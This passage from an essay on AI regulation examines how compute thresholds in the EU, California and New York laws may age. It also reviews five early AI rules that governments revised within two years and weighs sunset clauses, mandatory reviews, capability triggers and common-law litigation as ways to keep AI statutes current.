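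Ho acknowledges that companies often don't disclose how much computing they used, and that a critic has argued one of Ho's estimates could be up to nine times too high. Some improvements also help large models more than small ones. In one experiment, a newer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A group training a small model might therefore gain less than the average rate. Still, even at the low end of Ho's range, the computing needed to train the dangerous model would fall below the European threshold in less than four years.

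A developer may not have to wait for better methods. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, called the teacher. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the computing. If that ratio held for today's models, which is far from certain, a copy of a 10^26 FLOP model would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds. California counts the original training and any later modifications, but its definition doesn't mention the computing used to train the teacher. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover distilled models if their computing cost more than $5 million, but the amended act has no such clause.

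Computing thresholds still cover the newest and largest models, because their developers keep using more computing. The thresholds miss only models that match older levels of ability, which smaller developers can later build with less computing. California's legislators knew this and wrote into SB 53 that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

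Whether it matters that some models escape the law depends on the danger. Watching only the leading developers is reasonable if defences improve as an ability spreads, as they might for some kinds of hacking. This is harder to justify for biological weapons, because a model that could help someone make one in 2026 could still do so in 2029, when many more people could afford to train such a model.

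A fixed compute threshold can also become too strict. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rises 49% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $2 million in ten years, and a small company might exceed the threshold with a harmless model. California's law would require little of the company, because its revenue would be too low for the heavier duties. The EU has no revenue test for this purpose, so the company would have to persuade the Commission that its model was safe. The thresholds in these laws apply only to models with a wide range of uses, so they would not cover climate models, which Wang and colleagues worry compute thresholds may catch.

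### Who can update the thresholds

On paper, the EU has the quickest method. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission can do this without a new statute, but it also judges when a change is necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text as it stood on July 27, 2026, almost two years after the act entered into force.

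California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A simple number does better on both counts than a test of what a model can do. The department must also follow any federal definition that suits the law's purpose. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which lets officials raise its 10^26 threshold but not lower it, California might copy later increases.

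Starting in 2028, New York's new AI office must send the legislature its recommended changes. Before then, it can issue regulations requiring additional reports from developers, but the act does not expressly let it change the computing or revenue threshold.

### Five early rules that didn't last

The best evidence that early AI law won't freeze is how much of it governments have already changed.

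President Biden's October 2023 executive order had the Commerce Department require reports on the training and safety testing of any model above 10^26 FLOP. The Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Its threshold survives in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which also use its phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

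Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the country's first broad AI law in May 2024 despite stating "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems and to assess those systems every year. Technology companies warned that its costs would drive business out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Attempts to amend the law in the regular 2025 session failed, so legislators later delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

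A federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 AI law on April 27, 2026, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Governor Polis signed it on May 14. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said of the first, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

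The EU AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit, were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law postponed those duties to December 2, 2027, and gave products such as medical devices another year. But it also banned two more practices outright, starting December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

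In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess, before releasing a large model, whether it could cause critical harm. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned an expert report, which emphasised transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put the report's findings into SB 53, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto, even though it uses a compute threshold, as SB 1047 did.

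New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that industry pressure then conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed in March 2026, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also postponed the law's start to January 2027.

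| Rule | Starting point | Change | Time taken | Who pushed for the change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal executive order | Signed October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | 15 months | Trump and the Republican Party | Looser |
| Colorado AI Act | Signed May 2024 | Replaced May 2026 | 2 years | Technology companies, the governor and federal officials | Looser |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | Amended July 2026 | 2 years | The Commission and businesses | Mostly later, with two new bans |
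| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | SB 53 signed September 2025 | 1 year | Senator Wiener and AI safety groups | Weaker than the vetoed bill, stricter than no law |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 | 3 months | Technology companies and the governor | Mostly looser |

### How much the quick changes prove

All five changes took two years or less, whereas the 180-day rule for stored email has survived more than a decade of repeal attempts. The five changes give reason to doubt that the first AI laws will stay as written, especially the change in Colorado, where legislators replaced an entire statute in two weeks once they had agreed on what they wanted.

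But most of these rules had no time to become hard to change. Of the five, only the executive order was fully in force, and a president can revoke an executive order without Congress. Colorado's first law never took effect, and SB 1047 never became law. New York amended its act nine months before it was due to start. The EU postponed duties that had not begun and, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, it rolled back nothing already in force.

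If Colorado's law had required yearly assessments for ten years, assessors and compliant companies might have defended it. In May 2026 it had few such defenders. Some companies had already spent money preparing for the EU's August deadline, but that did not prevent the delay. This suggests that companies are much less attached to rules they have spent a year or two preparing for than to rules they have followed for a decade.

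Deadlines also made these changes easier. When a strict law is about to take effect, its opponents will soon face the burdens they fear unless it is changed, so they have a strong reason to seek a quick deal. Legislators who disagree about the rest of the law may still agree to delay it. A light law already in force creates no such deadline, so its critics may have to wait for a disaster or an election to change it.

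There is much less evidence about tightening existing laws. SB 53 and the Illinois audits made the law stricter, but neither California nor Illinois had an earlier frontier AI law to amend. The EU's two new bans did tighten an existing statute, though they passed in a package that also gave companies the delays they wanted. None of these changes had to get past a filibuster in the US Senate, so they are weak evidence of how long a federal AI statute would last.

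New York may provide a better test. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill that would have the new AI office set minimum standards for developers' safety plans (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill would restore some of the substance that the sponsors had given up two months earlier, and the companies that won those concessions would probably object.

California's Department of Technology is due to deliver its first advice on SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, by January 1, 2027. The law has been in force since the start of 2026, and developers have already published plans to comply with it. If the department recommends covering distilled models or smaller developers and the legislature agrees within a year, California will have tightened a frontier AI law that companies already relied on, which none of the five changes so far has done.

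## Laws built to expire or be updated

Yearly advice, which California uses for SB 53, is a mild way to keep a law current. Legislators can choose stronger ones, such as an expiry date. Some scholars think legislators should not write AI statutes yet, because early laws become hard to change. Others reply that the absence of a law also becomes hard to change.

### Acting early or waiting

Dickinson would wait and let courts apply general law. Dickinson starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's claim that much of the knowledge a good rule needs is scattered among millions of people, who often don't know what they want until they have to choose. Dickinson also notes that after a century of research, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for people, so legislators can hardly expect to get generative AI right. This is a good reason for modesty but a weaker one for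 delay, because on Hayek's account most of that knowledge will still be out of reach in ten years. Waiting helps mainly with things people can count, such as how often AI agents make unauthorised payments.

Dickinson's next premise is that fear and lobbying distort early laws. When elevators were new, Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York later barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m. In 2018 California rushed through a privacy law to head off a ballot measure, and industry lobbyists helped soften it. But elevators spread despite these rules, and Dickinson accepts that the privacy law expanded people's rights. Lobbyists also try to shape laws passed later, often with more money.

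The case for laws that expire or get updated depends most on the premise that mistakes are hard to undo. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that a statute "spawns compliance regimes that develop their own constituencies" and that a large state's mistake can spread. California's 1975 flammability standard for furniture became in effect a national one. Manufacturers met it with flame-retardant chemicals, some of them possibly toxic, and the state did not replace the test until 2013. However, governments have already revised several early AI rules within two years, though mostly before the rules took effect.

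The case against waiting relies on the same process. If no rule exists, companies design products, sign contracts and raise money on the assumption that none is coming, so a later rule costs them more and they fight it harder. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* warns that delay may produce "a new cadre of billionaires ready to capture future regulatory processes". Schneier and Sanders's *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (2026) puts spending by AI companies and their boosters on the 2026 elections at hundreds of millions of dollars. Congress had passed no general AI statute at the time. The spending fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because companies also spend money to shape laws that already exist, and Anthropic's share went to candidates who wanted stricter laws.

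People who favour early rules also have to show that the rules won't do much damage if they turn out to be wrong. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. This overstates the role of the standards, and some evidence suggests that rules can hold an industry back. Janßen and colleagues (2022) found that after the EU's data protection law took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and new ones appeared at half the previous rate. Many of the lost apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but probably not all. Neither example is strong evidence about AI rules in general, because a duty to publish a safety plan would cost far less than a rule that changes how every small developer earns money.

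Path dependence makes it harder to recover from either legislating too early or waiting too long, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Waiting is riskier when the harm would be irreversible or when the companies that would resist a rule are growing quickly. Legislating early is riskier when lawmakers have to guess at technical details and the people who would gain from an update are scattered. Lawmakers would risk less by acting early if they could make the statute easy to revise.

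### Ways to keep a law open to change

| Device | Who must act to change the law | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Nobody, since the legislature must act to keep it | The law ends |
| Mandatory review | The reviewer, and then usually the legislature | The law stays as it is |
| Threshold that an agency may update | The agency | The old number stays |
| Broad standard | A judge or regulator, in a particular dispute | The words stay, and people guess what they require |
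| Capability trigger | Whoever tests the models | The duty never begins |

Reviews are the easiest of these to pass and to ignore. Dickinson and Frazier want the statute to specify who conducts the review, what the reviewers measure and which findings require a revision, because otherwise the review can become "bureaucratic pageantry". A review has more effect when the reviewer can change the rule. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) describes devices that make new policy easier to adopt under set conditions, including procedures that prevent a filibuster.

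Members of Congress had always defended military bases in their own districts, so Congress had an independent commission draw up a list of bases to close. The closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 350 sites. A commission could update AI thresholds in the same way, but legislators would have to be willing to give up control, and Congress has not authorised another round of base closures since 2005.

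An agency with the power to change a threshold can do so without a new statute, but it may have to defend the change in court. Dickinson describes agency lawyers drafting rules with imagined lawsuits in mind, which makes even modest updates slow. A law could avoid this by setting a formula, such as halving a compute threshold every year, much as Congress has adjusted income tax brackets for inflation automatically since 1985. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then fall to 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. By Epoch AI's best guess, though, training a model that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would by then take only 10^23 FLOP for the same capability. The formula would miss that model while covering more and more harmless ones.

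A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the details for later, while a rule, such as a speed limit of 75 miles an hour, sets them in advance. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply. Montana began using a standard for daytime driving in 1995, but in 1998 its supreme court overturned the conviction of a man who had driven at 85, because drivers could not tell what speed was legal. The legislature then set a limit of 75.

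Some standards become stricter without anyone rewriting them. Dickinson cites a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI system as reasonably careful if it causes less harm than the average for everyone doing the same task, human or machine. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles and most self-driving cars have 2. While humans drive 90% of the miles, the average is 3.8, so a self-driving system with 3 crashes per million miles meets the standard. Once machines drive 90%, the average falls to 2.2 and the same system no longer meets it. The method only works for tasks that many others perform and harms that happen often enough to count, which rules out a catastrophe that has never happened.

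Legislatures can also leave standards to an outside body. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a public-private partnership set the standards and private auditors check compliance. The partnership could move faster than Congress, but companies would help write the standards they have to meet.

### Duties that wait for a signal

A capability trigger could require outside testing once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Unlike a compute threshold, it would cover a small, efficient model with that ability. But someone has to discover the ability first, and a developer has little incentive to look hard for it. The ability may also go unnoticed because a model may do better with tools or instructions that the testers never tried.

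Triggers can also go out of date. Since 1970 American law has provided extra weeks of unemployment benefit when the unemployment rate among a state's insured workers passes a set level. By 1990 a smaller share of the unemployed were collecting benefits, so that rate understated unemployment. Few states reached the trigger in the recession that followed, and Congress had to pass an emergency programme in 1991.

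The Financial Times opinion article *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty* calls for laws that take effect only once people know the technology's impact. That would suit help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, because the state can start paying after the losses begin. Rules against AI-assisted weapons would need to take effect earlier, because the first clear evidence of impact might be an attack.

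A sunrise clause delays a law until the government is ready for it. An article in The Fulcrum describes the clause as a checklist of conditions, such as whether the agency has the staff and money to enforce the law. This keeps the law from imposing duties that nobody can check, but it also lets opponents block the law by refusing to fund the agency. The article also suggests assigning different testing procedures to different laboratories and comparing the results. With only a handful of leading developers, one procedure could easily look better by chance.

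### The record of temporary laws

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) traces expiry dates in American laws from the colonial legislatures onward. When the first Congress debated its tariff law in 1789, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block repeal. James Madison's proposal to include one passed.

Gersen thinks temporary laws suit new risks because legislators decide again once they know more and any initial panic has faded. If their first decision was probably right, however, an expiry date mainly creates extra work and gives opponents a chance to end a good law.

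How often legislatures renew such laws is much less clear. Gersen had no comprehensive study to draw on and found that outcomes varied. Congress kept extending a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it hardly affected hiring, but let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992. It also let the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years. *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) stresses that expectations also matter, because a company that is sure a temporary law will be renewed will treat it as permanent.

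Partial counts suggest that laws that benefit someone financially are often renewed. In December 2015 Congress revived about fifty tax breaks that had expired a year earlier, and made about twenty of them permanent. Many other expiry dates have little effect. Congress often authorises spending on a programme for only a few years, but the programme can continue as long as Congress keeps funding it. In 2024 more than $500 billion went to programmes whose authorisations had expired.

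States ran the broadest experiment. Starting in 1976, about half of them passed laws that would end agencies or regulations unless a periodic review justified them. This took a lot of work, and Gersen cites the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi, who concluded that the reviews abolished only trivial rules, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway.

Legislators may renew an expiring law without updating it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking* notes that Congress added privacy protections in 2006 when parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks, came up for renewal. The same year, Congress renewed for 25 years a temporary part of the Voting Rights Act that required some states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules. It chose not to change the formula that selected those places, which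 used data from 1972 and earlier. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula as outdated, which made the approval requirement unenforceable. The deadline had made Congress reconsider the law, as intended, but legislators found it easier to renew the old formula than to agree on a new one.

Kysar (2011), a leading critic, argues that expiry dates tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen gives one reason the information may be poor. Companies rush to use a temporary benefit before it ends and avoid expensive changes to meet a temporary burden. Under a three-year liability shield, AI companies might hurry products to market, so the shield would seem to have caused a boom. Under a three-year testing duty, they might hire a few contractors and never build proper laboratories, so the duty would seem useless. Congress could then renew the shield and drop the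 duty because of behavior that the expiry dates had caused.

A temporary law can also have permanent effects. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian paternalism, path dependence, and temporary law*, see this as an advantage and regard such a law as a kind of nudge. If a city banned smoking in bars for a year, for example, owners would learn whether they lost customers, and some might keep their bars smoke-free afterward. A temporary testing requirement could similarly leave behind trained testers and customers who expect test results, but a temporary immunity could leave behind companies that cannot survive without it.

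### Paying for the same law again and again

Another objection is that expiry dates invite repeated lobbying. Suppose a tax break is worth $100 million a year to an industry, and each year's benefit counts for 10% less than the previous year's because it comes later. By Gersen's formula, a permanent break is worth $1 billion today and a three-year break $271 million. If Congress renews the three-year break forever, all the terms together are also worth $1 billion today. So in this simple case an expiry date doesn't increase the total the industry would be willing to spend. But it lets legislators bargain for the industry's support every three years, which gives them a reason to keep a useful provision temporary.

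Gersen replies that repeated bargaining can make lobbyists more honest, because a lobbyist who exaggerates the cost of a rule has to face the same committee at the next renewal. Permanent laws also attract lobbying, since their supporters must keep defending them against repeal. The point about honesty is persuasive only if legislators can check lobbyists' earlier claims, so a temporary AI law should require companies to report their actual costs and incidents.

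### Why a sunset is not neutral

An expiry date greatly increases the Senate support a law needs to stay in force. A permanent law survives if 41 senators are willing to filibuster its repeal, while a temporary one usually needs 60 votes to be renewed. If the Senate split 50–50 over both a duty to test AI models and a shield that protects developers from lawsuits, each would survive if it were permanent but would usually lapse if it were temporary.

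| Law | If permanent | If it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test models | Developers must keep testing | Developers may stop testing |
| Shield from lawsuits | Victims still cannot sue | Victims can sue again |

Because a law with an expiry date lapses if legislators deadlock, an expiry date on a duty favours developers, and one on a liability shield favours people harmed by AI. The senators who want to end Section 230 two years after enactment are applying an expiry date to an immunity. If most AI rules are duties, deadlock will usually free a company that proposes "sunsets for all AI rules" from them, even though its proposal may sound even-handed.

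Companies that benefit from a temporary legal protection are better organised to campaign for its renewal than the public is to campaign for renewing a duty on companies. The Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability and the ban on taxing internet access both began as short-term measures and lasted for decades. But civil-rights groups won several renewals of a Voting Rights Act provision that protected voters and burdened state governments by requiring some states to get federal approval before changing their voting rules.

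Legislators could use this asymmetry by making a basic duty permanent and any immunity temporary. If they grant immunity in exchange for a duty, they could make the immunity end whenever the duty does. The June draft of the Great American AI Act lacked such a link. A permanent duty could still become too strict. Detailed requirements that depend on current technology, such as a particular test or compute threshold, are better suited to an expiry date than the general duty to take care.

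### Can judges keep up?

Dickinson's alternative to all these devices is the common law. A libel claim has never required a human author. In 1983 a Georgia court considered a telephone company's liability for a directory that printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The common law can also help people who can't explain what went wrong inside a machine. In 2013 a federal judge let drivers sue Toyota over cars that accelerated by themselves, although their expert could not identify the exact software fault. Dickinson concedes that opaque AI systems will make rules based on fault harder to apply, but notes that courts could adopt strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove carelessness.

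These tools are flexible, but a new reading of the law becomes binding on other courts only after an appeal.

| Case | Filed | Appeals ruling | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zeran v. AOL* | April 1996 | November 1997 | 1 year 7 months |
| Suit over Snapchat's speed filter | May 2019 | May 2021 | 2 years |
| *Anderson v. TikTok* | May 2022 | August 2024 | 2 years 3 months |
| *Thaler v. Perlmutter* | June 2022 | March 2025 | 2 years 9 months |
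| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | May 2020 | September 2026 | 6 years 4 months |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | None | Settled in January 2026 |

A handful of well-known cases cannot show what is typical, but these show a trade-off between speed and evidence. The faster appeals decided legal questions or relied on allegations that nobody had yet tested, while *Ross* took far longer because the court first had to examine thousands of headnotes. Dickinson and Frazier value lawsuits for the facts they bring out, but the quickest rulings come before most of those facts are available. The ruling in *Ross* also came nearly four years after ChatGPT's release and concerned a system that didn't generate text.

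Dickinson uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking, to show how badly a technology statute can age. Congress extended it in 1996 to almost any computer connected to the internet, and prosecutors and employers began to use it against people who had merely broken a computer-use policy. Regional appeals courts disagreed for years about whether that was a crime. The Supreme Court did not settle the question until 2021, 25 years after Congress extended the act. In its first interpretation of the act, it ruled six to three for a police officer who had misused a licence-plate database.

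Dickinson and Frazier admit that courts can be slow but argue that delay is sometimes better than locking in a mistake. Lawsuits can also change behaviour long before an appeal. In November 2025, while Garcia's suit was still pending, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Such pressure works best when harms are frequent, victims can trace them to a company, and the company can afford to pay.

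A catastrophe caused by a far more capable system might meet none of those conditions, and a court could act only after it had happened. Dickinson and Frazier would allow narrow, temporary statutes for new risks of that scale. But a deadlocked Congress could let a safety duty in such a statute expire just as the systems it covered were becoming more dangerous.
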